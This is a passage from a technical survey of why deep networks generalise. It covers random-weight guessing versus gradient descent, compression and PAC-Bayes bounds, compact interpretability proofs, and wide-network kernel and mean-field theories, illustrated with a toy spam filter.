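This proof works only if weights have a limited set of values that includes zero. A weight drawn from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly zero, so random draws would never switch off a surplus neuron this way. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for ReLU networks whose weights can take any value between $-M$ and $M$. Surplus neurons get high thresholds and weak incoming signals, which keep their outputs at zero over a range of weights. The weights leaving those neurons can then take any allowed value. The weights that reproduce the small network can also vary a little without changing the output much. If the random network is 1,000 neurons wide and the small one 10, about 99% of the weights between two hidden layers are free.

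The result concerns a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ training examples to within a tolerance $\tau$. Suppose that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the true function to within $\tau/2$ everywhere. Then, with high probability, the chance that the random network is off by more than $\tau$ on a new input is at most about

$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The random network has roughly $W^2D$ weights, so the bound is much better than one based on the number of weights when $W$ is much larger than $wd$. The factor $d$ is there because a small change to a weight can have a growing effect from layer to layer, and it can be smaller for networks that resist such changes. The bound holds for any small network that approximates the truth well enough, so nobody has to know which one it is.

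Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter $m$ of the training targets, which the random network must still fit. For the proof, they attach a memorising device to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each altered example and is zero elsewhere. The bound becomes

$$\frac{W(wD+m)d}{n}$$

The extra error disappears if the fraction of altered examples tends to zero. If the fraction stays fixed at $\rho$, the bound levels off at about $W\rho$, though this version of the result also requires the network's depth to grow with the number of examples. Ignoring constants, $W\rho$ reaches 1 when 1% of the targets are altered and the network is 100 neurons wide. The bound is on a probability, so a value of 1 is uninformative. Fitting wrong labels can therefore be compatible with generalisation, but this proof does not explain why very wide networks generalise when a fixed proportion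 of the labels is wrong.

### Does gradient descent do better than guessing?

Chiang and others ran guess-and-check on small image problems and found that the networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. The training set has to be tiny because guessing by coin toss gets all 16 labels right on average once in 65,536 attempts, and each further label halves the chance.

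When the initial weights were drawn from the range −1 to 1, as in the experiments by Chiang and others, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard initial weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check barely changed, because multiplying all the weights in one layer by the same positive number does not change the labels that their ReLU network assigns. Large initial weights make gradient descent less accurate because they produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the labels are correct. Training then nearly stops, with some images still close to the decision boundary.

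Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but made little difference to guess-and-check. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, which found larger margins. Extra depth made both methods worse, so they attribute that effect to the architecture, although they do not claim that depth is always harmful.

This is strong evidence against the claim that gradient descent adds little. But random networks still labelled 82.8% of the test images correctly after 16 examples, when chance is about 50%. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why overparameterised networks generalise at all and why some generalise better than others. In the LeNet experiment, the architecture explains much of why the networks generalise at all, but the improvement from 83% to 96% depends on training.

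*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check can be much worse than gradient descent. It returns to matrix factorisation, where width is the inner dimension of the product and depth is the number of factors. As width increases with the measurements fixed, guess-and-check's chance of predicting the unmeasured part of the matrix well approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. This is because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured part gives no information about the rest. Earlier work had proved that, at depth two and with suitable measurements, gradient descent starting from small values succeeds with high probability at any width.

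Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is almost certain to be close to rank 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the true matrix also has rank 1, the probability of guess-and-check failing shrinks in proportion to $1/D$ as the number of factors $D$ grows. They observed both effects in experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements.

### How the results fit together

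The results seem to conflict, but they make different assumptions about the networks and the data.

| Work | Random networks | Training data | Result for random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues (2020) | infinitely wide (approximation) | 10,000 digit images | about as accurate as trained networks |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | limited set of weight values | labels from a narrow network | low error once data exceed roughly $k\log q$ |
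| Madhow and Wang | ReLU, continuous weights | a small network fits the truth | low error once data exceed roughly $wdWD$ |
| Peleg and Hein | small image classifiers | 16 images in the main example | above chance but below gradient descent |
| Alexander and colleagues, width | continuous weights, linear or tanh | fixed number of measurements | no better than chance in the limit |
| Alexander and colleagues, depth | linear, normalised weights | true matrix has rank 1 | near-perfect in the limit |

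The positive theorems need more data as the network gets wider. If the number of examples is fixed and the width keeps growing, both theorems eventually guarantee nothing, and Alexander and colleagues prove failure in this setting. With enough data, the theorems guarantee low error, but not that guess-and-check will match gradient descent.

Random sampling at infinite width can work for digits and fail for matrices because digits resemble one another. A wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the label of one handwritten 7 helps predict the labels of others. Matrix factorisation is equivalent to a network whose inputs are all perpendicular. With linear or tanh neurons, the outputs for those inputs become independent as the network widens, so no training example helps predict another. Depth helps because it introduces a preference for low rank, and the true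 matrix in the theorem happens to have low rank.

Whether the volume hypothesis holds therefore depends on the architecture, the task and the amount of data. A bias in the architecture can explain a lot of generalisation, but it cannot always replace the bias of gradient descent.

### When the simple function is wrong

A preference for simple functions helps only if the truth is simple. Suppose that email from unknown senders is spam if it mentions a prize, and email from known senders is spam if it contains a link. This rule fits the training data from the first section, where links and prizes always appear together. A filter with three neurons can compute it from the score

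$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3) - \tfrac12$$

but this fixes all 13 of its weights. The link detector fixes only seven. With five possible values per weight, the link detector therefore has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ settings for every one that gives this version of the true rule. Other versions of each would change the exact ratio. Guess-and-check would probably find a simpler function that mislabels some new mail.

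The guarantees for guess-and-check do not cover this failure, because they apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* similarly argues that simple solutions to hard problems, such as image recognition, probably rely on superficial features, or shortcuts, that work on held-out test data but fail when conditions change. The paper proposes distrusting such solutions, and uses a small network to detect shortcuts in a data set, since anything a small network learns easily may be one.

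A simplicity bias can also be too strong even when conditions stay the same. Mingard and colleagues, citing Shah and others (2020), point out that complex functions then become hard to find. They could not strengthen the bias much in their own networks, so their experiments show the harm from a bias that is too weak more clearly than the harm from one that is too strong.

### Is there a readable network inside?

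The counting proofs use a small network as a witness, meaning that its existence guarantees a large volume of good weight settings in a larger network. The proofs compare the volume of settings that contain a copy of the witness with the volume of bad settings. If the first is much larger, a random network that fits the data will probably generalise. But that network may be one of the many good ones that do not contain a copy. The proofs therefore do not guarantee that people could understand how it generalises by finding a small network inside it and studying only those few neurons.

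A small change to the prize detector shows how this can happen:

$$h_1 = x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_3, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + 0.2\,h_2 - \tfrac12$$

This filter labels all eight kinds of message as the prize detector does, but its second neuron is active and mixes links with unknown senders. The mixture never shifts the score enough to change a label. With continuous weights, a random filter that detects prizes is much more likely to have this kind of harmless activity than to have a neuron whose outgoing weight is exactly zero. In a network with thousands of neurons, the useful computation could also be spread across all of them.

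Even a network that contained the witness might be hard to read. The proofs require the witness to be narrow, and a narrow network may rely on superposition, as the mixed filter from the first section does. Some arrangements can be produced by more weight settings than others. With five possible values per weight, 125 settings give the prize detector with its second neuron switched off, and only one gives the exact weights of the mixed filter. But there are many other ways to mix the same facts, so this count does not establish that readable arrangements are more common overall.

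The random-weight account is also harder to apply to trained networks, because gradient descent does not draw weights at random. Mingard and colleagues think gradient descent probably makes feature learning possible. If so, the account omits the process that forms many of a trained network's parts.

The memorising device in Madhow and Wang's proof would be especially useful to find in a network, because it would keep the general rule separate from the wrong labels. People could then remove the memorised examples and study the rule alone. But Madhow and Wang use the device only to prove that a suitable witness exists, and they do not expect a random network to contain it.

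## Compression and guarantees for single models

The guarantees for guess-and-check depend on how often a random draw produces a suitable function. People train networks instead of drawing them at random, so they need a guarantee that holds regardless of how the network was found. Data compression provides one such guarantee. If a network fits its training data and can be described in a short enough file, it will probably do well on new data from the same source.

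### The Occam bound

The argument starts with a code, chosen before anyone sees the data. The code gives each function $h$ its own string of $\ell(h)$ bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Short strings are scarce in any such code, because

$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)} \le 1$$

Now consider one function whose true error is above $\varepsilon$. The chance that it gets $n$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. We give each function its own threshold $\varepsilon(h)$, chosen so that

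$$e^{-n\varepsilon(h)} = \delta\, 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

A function with a longer description gets a higher threshold. Adding up over all functions, the chance that any of them fits every example despite a true error above its threshold is at most $\delta$. Solving for the threshold gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with zero training error satisfies

$$L_D(h) \le \frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

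With 50,000 examples, $\delta = 0.01$ and a description of 10,000 bits, the true error is at most about 14%. A million weights stored as 32-bit numbers take up 32 million bits, for which the formula gives a bound of about 444. This guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is lost once the description is longer than about nine kilobytes. Guaranteeing an error below 1% would require a description of at most about 700 bits.

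When the training error is not zero, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a similar proof to show that

$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This version is weaker, since the same 10,000 bits now allow a gap of 26 percentage points. If every function in a finite class has a description of the same length, the formula is essentially the classical guarantee from the first section. But the code can also cover every function a network could compute, because the only description length in the formula is the trained network's.

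The Occam bound also passes the random-label test, which the older measures of capacity failed. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes in effect describes those labels, and nearly all such lists take about 166,000 bits to describe. At that length the bound on the error rate is above 1, so it correctly gives no guarantee.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Writing down every weight exactly is wasteful if many nearby values would do as well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take advantage of this by covering a whole distribution of weight settings, $Q$, chosen after training. They compare it with a prior $P$, a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. When the training error is close to zero, the bound is approximately

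$$L_D(Q) \lesssim L_S(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

where $L_D(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ are average errors over settings drawn from $Q$. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$, is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over the same settings and measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior.

For example, suppose the prior makes all values of a weight between −1 and 1 equally likely. If the network works with that weight anywhere in an interval of width 0.5, the weight adds $\ln 4$ to the divergence, or two bits. If the interval is only 0.002 wide, the weight adds about ten bits. A weight that can take any value between −1 and 1 adds nothing, so a network with millions of weights can still have a low total. If $Q$ consists of a single function with prior probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$, the bound reduces to the Occam bound, apart from small terms.

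The prior has to be chosen before the training data is seen. Otherwise, someone could train a network, put all the prior probability on it and report a divergence of zero, even if the network had memorised random labels. The prior doesn't have to be true, and the training algorithm doesn't have to use it. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser, but the bound is still valid.

### From handwritten digits to language models

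Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first useful bounds on generalisation error for networks with far more weights than training examples. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights and were trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy searched for a broad distribution of weights around the solution that still classified the images well. They centred the prior on the random initial weights because those did not depend on the images.

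The bounds on the error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. For the 600-neuron network with the lowest bound, the KL divergence was equivalent to about 7,400 bits, compared with the 15 million bits needed to store its 471,000 weights as 32-bit numbers. When the same kind of network memorised random labels, the divergence was about 39 times as large and the bound no longer guaranteed anything. The bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from the cloud each time it is used. They were at least five times the error of such networks on the test images, which was about 3%.

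In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used standard compression methods to extend such guarantees to ImageNet, but they called their bounds "far from tight". Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by training them in a small random subspace:

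$$\theta = \theta_0 + Rw$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a random starting point and $R$ is a fixed random matrix. A computer can regenerate both from a short seed, so the file only needs to store the short list $w$, rounded to a few values. Their best digit classifier fit in 0.38 kilobytes.

| Work | Network and data | Upper limit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | up to 2.4 million weights, two groups of digits | 16.1–22.3% error | 50% |
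| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | 96.5% error | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST, ten digits | 11.6% error | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% error | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 93.5% error | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues also report a much lower bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites to show how tight these bounds can be. But that figure depends on a prior built from data. They trained a network on some of the images, centred the prior on the result and calculated the bound from the rest. This is legitimate, but Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that it explains little, because nearly all the learning happens while the prior is being built. The bound is then little more than a test on held-out images, whereas the 58.2% bound covers the whole of training.

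The comparisons between networks may be more informative than the bounds themselves. Of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 weights, the convolutional one compressed better and had a better bound than the fully connected one. It lost this advantage when the pixels were shuffled, which destroyed the local patterns that convolutional networks use. When the labels were shuffled, every error bound rose to 100%. The method therefore detects a match between the network and the data.

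Guarantees are harder to prove for language models, because their loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats passages of 1,024 tokens as independent examples. For a heavily compressed model with the GPT-2 architecture, it proves a loss of at most 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The model could still be wrong about the next token up to 96.17% of the time.

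Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, keep the context fixed and ask how the loss would change if each next token were drawn afresh. Every token then counts as a data point. They studied the Pythia family of language models, which has between 70 million and 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because it did not compress properly. For a model with $N$ weights, stored at $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens, the gap between true and training loss is at most about

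$$C\ln V + S\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + q, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $S$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $q$ is the loss added by rounding the weights. The third term is the cost of mixing in a little random guessing, which keeps the worst possible loss finite.

In their worked example, with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Such a model has a training loss of around 2 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. Engineers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computing keep the ratio of tokens to weights roughly constant as models grow. If the number of bits per weight is also fixed, $C$ stays the same while $S$ and $q$ fall, so larger models get somewhat better guarantees.

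Finzi and colleagues also estimate the information in a model from its training curve. A sender can compress the training text using the model's own predictions as it learns, and a receiver who trains an identical copy while decoding the text ends up with both the text and the model. The extra bits this takes, compared with compressing the text using the finished model, set an upper limit on the information in the model. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, which means larger models contain less information per training token. At the sizes they tested, the estimate gave worse bounds than counting bits, but they expect it to give better ones at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

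These results explain less about why neural networks generalise than they first appear to. The models are trained on 20 tokens per weight, so they are not overparameterised in the usual sense and do not interpolate their data. The guarantee applies to predicting the next token in contexts like those in the training text, and Finzi and colleagues note that extending it to whole passages needs more work.

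### How much of the mystery is left?

Wilson thinks that bounds like these, together with soft preferences, remove most of the mystery: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Instead of forbidding complicated functions, a learner can allow all of them and prefer the simple ones. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$:

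$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Many 15th-degree polynomials pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the penalty grows with the power, with $\gamma = 10$, the one with the smallest penalty puts about 0.9 of its weight on $x$ and 0.09 on $x^2$. It predicts 0.47 at $x = 0.5$, close to the 0.5 of a straight line. If all powers are penalised equally, the weight spreads evenly over them and the prediction is 0.07. Both versions can fit any 16 points with different values of $x$, including pure noise, so they have the same capacity. In Wilson's experiments with three regression problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with a growing penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

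He argues that large networks behave similarly. They can fit random labels, but when the data have structure they find a compressible solution. Gaussian processes, which do not use gradient descent, also fit wrong CIFAR-10 labels exactly and still generalise reasonably well. On this view, benign overfitting and double descent are not specific to neural networks.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that no existing theory could describe these networks, but a less convincing explanation of why bigger networks do better. Wilson says that larger networks often compress into smaller files and cites Lotfi and colleagues, among others, but their paper lists as a limitation that its bounds favour smaller models, even though larger ones tend to generalise better. He also uses the guess-and-check results to argue that respectable generalisation doesn't require the optimiser's biases, but this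 leaves out the improvement over guess-and-check that Peleg and Hein attributed to gradient descent.

Wilson lists the learning of internal features among the properties that do set neural networks apart and that researchers still understand poorly. Features are also what interpretability researchers most want to explain, so his account barely addresses whether explaining generalisation could make networks interpretable by design.

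### Does "simple" do the work of a theorem?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in August 2026 that accounts like Wilson's rely on simplicity's good reputation. The classical theorems give guarantees for whole classes of functions, and a small class of very complicated functions gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. The newer accounts take a property of a single function, such as having a short description, call it simplicity, and treat a preference for it as an application of Occam's razor.

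They add that the simplicity of a single function is not well defined, because it depends on the language used to describe it. One code could describe the spam filter's prize detector in one bit and the link detector in a thousand, and another code could do the reverse. Counting parameters has the same problem. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension.

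Wilson argues that the choice of programming language matters little because a compiler can translate any language into another, so description lengths differ by at most the length of the compiler. He puts this at a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. The argument works for language models but not for the image experiments, where there are only 50,000 examples and a five-kilobyte compiler would raise the Occam bound by 55 percentage points.

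The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems about single trained models, and seem to provide what Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. In a footnote, they reply that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

Short descriptions help in the Occam bound only because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck. Someone could pick a patternless function before seeing any data and give it a one-bit description. If the function then fits all 50,000 examples, the bound correctly limits its true error to about 0.01%. The guarantee holds because the function was chosen in advance and then predicted 50,000 examples correctly, not because it is simple. This is still the classical argument about the size of a class, applied to many classes at once.

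But the guarantee does not assume that the world is simple. Anyone can compress a trained network, put the compressed length into the formula and get a valid bound, provided that they fixed the code in advance and the examples are independent draws from one source. The experiments with shuffled pixels and labels also showed that real data suit the usual codes. The objection still holds in a narrower form, because although a theorem links compression to generalisation, researchers have only observed, not proved, that training on real data produces compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues concede that their training curves show that language models contain little information per token but do not explain why.

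Even when the bounds hold, they seldom predict the test error. One bound for CIFAR-10, for example, guarantees only that the error is at most 58%. Simon and colleagues expect the coming theory of deep learning to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over such worst-case guarantees.

### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

A different kind of guarantee depends on understanding how a network works. Suppose a spam filter takes 23 yes-or-no facts about each email instead of three. Proving by brute force that it always detects prizes would mean running it on about 8.4 million kinds of message. If the filter is a larger version of the mixed filter, with no negative incoming weights and the other 22 facts cancelling between its two neurons, someone who understands the cancellation can give a much shorter proof by checking only the weights for each of those 22 facts and the two possible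 values of the prize input.

Gross, Agrawal and others (2024) tried this on real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to find the largest number in a short list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, brute force means checking about 16.8 million lists. But the networks used a simple mechanism in which the attention layer gave the most weight to the largest number and copied it to the output. A proof can check these two steps separately, for small groups of numbers instead of whole lists, and so guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less computation.

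They compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more faithful account of the mechanism improved them. Shorter proofs also seemed to require and provide more understanding. Such proofs are a demanding test of an explanation because they have to allow for everything it leaves out.

Small errors with no apparent structure were the main obstacle. If 100 parts of a network might each shift the output by up to 0.01, the shifts will usually largely cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. Without information about their pattern, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In larger networks, this allowance could easily make the guarantee useless.

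In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and others (2025) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations. Their explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for just under half of the networks, while earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. Both studies used tasks in which people can list every input and its correct answer. That is impossible for photographs of dogs, so compact proofs do not replace bounds based on samples.

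### Short descriptions that nobody can read

Understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, but a short description of a network does not necessarily reveal its parts. Each number in the 0.38-kilobyte digit classifier's file multiplies a random pattern spread across the network, so changing one number changes many weights. None of the numbers stands for a loop, a stroke or any other feature of a digit. The file is short because a computer can regenerate the random patterns, which does not help a person understand the network.

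The Occam bound depends only on the function, so the short description "spam if it mentions a prize" gives the mixed filter the same guarantee as the prize detector. A PAC-Bayes bound on the weights can distinguish them. With the five possible values per weight from the previous section, the prize detector takes about 14 bits, while the exact weights of the mixed filter take about 21. But the prize detector needs fewer bits only because it has an unused neuron, and the link detector takes 14 bits too.

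Readable descriptions can also be long. Each line of a table of 50,000 emails and their labels is easy to read, but the table is far too long to support any guarantee about new mail. Anyone who looks for a network's parts by searching for a short description therefore also has to restrict the description's language to terms that refer to things a person can recognise and test.

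## Wide-network limits and feature learning

Compression bounds apply to a finished network and don't describe how its internal features formed. To study how they form, theorists often let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. Each neuron then has a negligible effect on its own, so theorists only need to track averages over the neurons. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes real gases well. But there are different ways to take the limit, and in one of them the network learns no internal features.

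### Why features freeze

Consider a network with one input $x$, one layer of $N$ neurons and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i x)$$

where $\phi$ is the function that each neuron applies, such as ReLU, and the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as random numbers of ordinary size. The random terms largely cancel, and the factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps their sum at an ordinary size too.

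Suppose training has to change the output by 1. Changing one weight changes the output by only about $1/\sqrt N$ times as much. But gradient descent moves all the weights at once, each in a direction that helps, so each has to move by only about $1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.01. As $N$ goes to infinity, the change in each weight shrinks to zero, but the output still changes by 1.

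Because the weights stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is almost a linear function of them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient on the right works as a long list of fixed features of $x$, and training only decides how heavily to weigh each one. This is linear regression, with features that come from the architecture and the random start. The outcome depends on these features only through the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and others introduced in 2018:

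$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. Researchers call this kind of training lazy.

### Strong directions first

Suppose the training data consist of two similar emails, and the kernel for them is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A step on either email moves the output for the other by 80% as much as it moves its own. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the list of errors $r$ changes at the rate $-Kr$. The error the emails share, in the direction $(1, 1)$, then shrinks like $e^{-1.8t}$, and the difference between their errors, in the direction $(1, -1)$, shrinks independently like $e^{-0.2t}$. The rates 1.8 and 0.2 are the strengths of the two directions (the eigenvalues of $K$).

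If the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at zero, the network has to learn equal amounts of each pattern.

| Time | Shared part learned | Difference learned | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 10% | 0.34 and 0.25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33% | 0.65 and 0.32 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.99 and 0.01 |

The network treats the emails alike at first and learns to tell them apart much later. If similar emails usually deserve the same label, the difference is probably noise, and stopping training early leaves most of it unlearned. If the difference is real, the network takes nine times as long to learn it as to learn the shared part.

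This limit provides both parts of an explanation of generalisation. The network is biased towards the kernel's strong directions, and this bias matches the true function to the extent that the function lies along them. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict test error for any target function from the kernel and the structure of the data. On realistic data, the theory also explains why these models prefer simple functions.

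However, the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. An extreme case is parity functions, each of which takes a particular group of yes-or-no facts and outputs whether an odd number of them are true. With $d$ facts there are $2^d$ such functions, and a small network can compute any of them. But a frozen kernel divides a limited total strength among them before any labels are used. If the total is 1 and there are 30 facts, the average parity gets less than a billionth. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) cites proofs that frozen kernels cannot learn parities from any reasonable amount of data.

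The limit is even less useful for finding learned parts, because training in this limit doesn't change how the hidden neurons respond to an email. It may still describe small adjustments to a network that has already learned its features, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear.

### When features change

Replacing $1/\sqrt N$ with $1/N$ changes this. Each weight now affects the output by only about $1/N$ times its own change, so even when the effects of all $N$ neurons add up, each weight has to move by about 1 to change the output by about 1, however wide the network is. In this limit, called the mean-field limit, theorists describe the layer by the distribution of its neurons' weights, which changes during training.

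The scale of the output has a similar effect in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others (2019), training a network with 200 ReLU neurons to match the output of one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and their directions clustered around those of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the loss still fell.

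In the first case, a person could see the three features in a plot of the weights. But the task came from a network with three neurons, so there were three clear directions to find. In general, "feature learning" means only that the hidden neurons' responses change during training, which may not make them easier to understand.

### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Infinitely many neurons might give a network abilities that no real network has. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that, in one setting, they do not. Their learner does not use gradient descent. It starts from a random distribution over weight settings and multiplies the probability of each setting by

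$$e^{-N\beta \hat L}$$

where $\hat L$ is the mean squared error on the training data and $\beta$ determines how strongly the learner favours a good fit. The task is to learn a function of $d$ yes-or-no facts when all $2^d$ combinations are equally likely.

The theorem concerns polynomial amounts of data, which grow no faster than some fixed power of $d$. With 100 facts, $d^2$ is 10,000, while the number of combinations is about $10^{30}$. For a fixed number of layers, an infinitely wide network can learn a function from polynomially many examples exactly when some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the function with a small error. The same condition determines whether a network of some polynomial width can learn the function from polynomially many examples. Small networks can compute parities, so the mean-field learner can learn them from polynomial data,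 whereas the frozen kernel cannot.

Vaintrob and Hänni measure a function's complexity by how rarely random weights produce it. The chance that a random network of width $N$ comes within a given error of the function shrinks roughly like $e^{-Ns}$, where $s$ is the function's complexity per neuron. The network can learn a function from a polynomial amount of data if and only if $s$ is polynomial in $d$.

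The proof that a small network guarantees a low cost replaces each of the network's $W$ neurons with a large group of near-copies and rescales the weights, which leaves the output almost unchanged. Only about $W + d + 1$ numbers per neuron have to be close to particular values, and the rest can stay random. The cost per neuron therefore does not depend on the large network's width.

Vaintrob and Hänni turn a wide network back into a small one by sampling its neurons. They split the kernel's directions in each layer into strong ones, called active, and weak ones, called lazy. The strengths add up to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can have a strength of 0.01 or more. The small network keeps the sampled neurons' behaviour along the active directions and replaces the rest with fresh random noise. They prove that the small network's output is close to the wide network's for every input,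 not just on average.

The guarantees for guess-and-check weaken as the random network gets wider, but here the number of examples needed does not depend on the width. Since the output is an average over the neurons, a wide random network's output is close to zero. The network can fit the data only if many neurons shift together, which forces it to learn features.

The theorem requires the neurons' outputs to be bounded, which excludes ordinary ReLU. It also assumes that inputs consist of uniformly random yes-or-no facts, which real images and text do not resemble. It addresses how many examples are needed, not how much computing time, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds the distribution they study.

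The guarantee also gets much worse with depth, because the number of layers appears in the exponent. If two layers needed $100^4$ examples and each extra layer multiplied that by $100^2$, ten layers would need $100^{20}$. The bound is still polynomial in $d$ for any fixed depth, but it has no practical value for a deep network.

### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob suggests that the mean-field limit could also provide units for interpretation. Each neuron in a layer would have one of a limited number of "jobs", and the weight between two neurons would depend only on their jobs, apart from random variation. The number of jobs would depend on the task, not the width. In a network that computes a logic circuit, for example, each job might correspond to one gate. A person could then study the jobs instead of individual neurons.

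Vaintrob conjectures that large networks may contain many simple circuits of this kind, which compete for shared resources such as the total size of the weights. But he does not expect this to explain everything inside a network. Some circuits depend on one or a few neurons that no others duplicate, and a theory that averages over many similar neurons does not apply to them.

The experiment with 200 neurons fits the idea well, since its neurons settled into three groups. The theorem gives the idea weaker support, because it shows only that a limited number of directions matter in each layer. The neurons could be spread evenly over those directions without forming groups, and two researchers could then divide the same layer into jobs in different ways.

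Jobs may be hard to interpret even when they are clearly separate. Suppose we make 1,000 copies of each of the two neurons in the mixed spam filter from the first section. The wide filter has exactly two jobs. Neurons with one job respond to links, prizes and unknown senders, and neurons with the other respond to links and unknown senders. Grouping the neurons by job removes the redundancy, so a person has two groups to inspect instead of 2,000 neurons. But the facts are still in superposition, as mixed as they were in the small filter.

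### A signal channel and a reservoir

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) keep the tangent kernel but recalculate it at every moment of training, so their theory allows features to change and doesn't require infinite width. They present it as a single explanation of benign overfitting, double descent, implicit bias and grokking (a long delay between memorising and generalising).

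Let $J(t)$ be the table showing how much each training output responds to each weight at time $t$, so that the kernel is $K(t) = J(t)J(t)^\top$. If $P(t)$ is the matrix that turns the errors at the start of training into those at time $t$, then

$$\mathcal W = \int_0^T P(t)^\top K(t)\,P(t)\,dt$$

records how much training reduced the loss along each pattern of error. The patterns with some reduction make up the signal channel, and those with none make up the reservoir.

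The simplest reservoir comes from two identical emails labelled 1 and 0. The network must give both the same output, which ends up at ½. The remaining errors, +½ and −½, push every weight equally in opposite directions, so they change no weights and cannot affect the output for any test email. Litman and Guo prove that no pattern in the reservoir can affect test outputs, however much the kernel changes.

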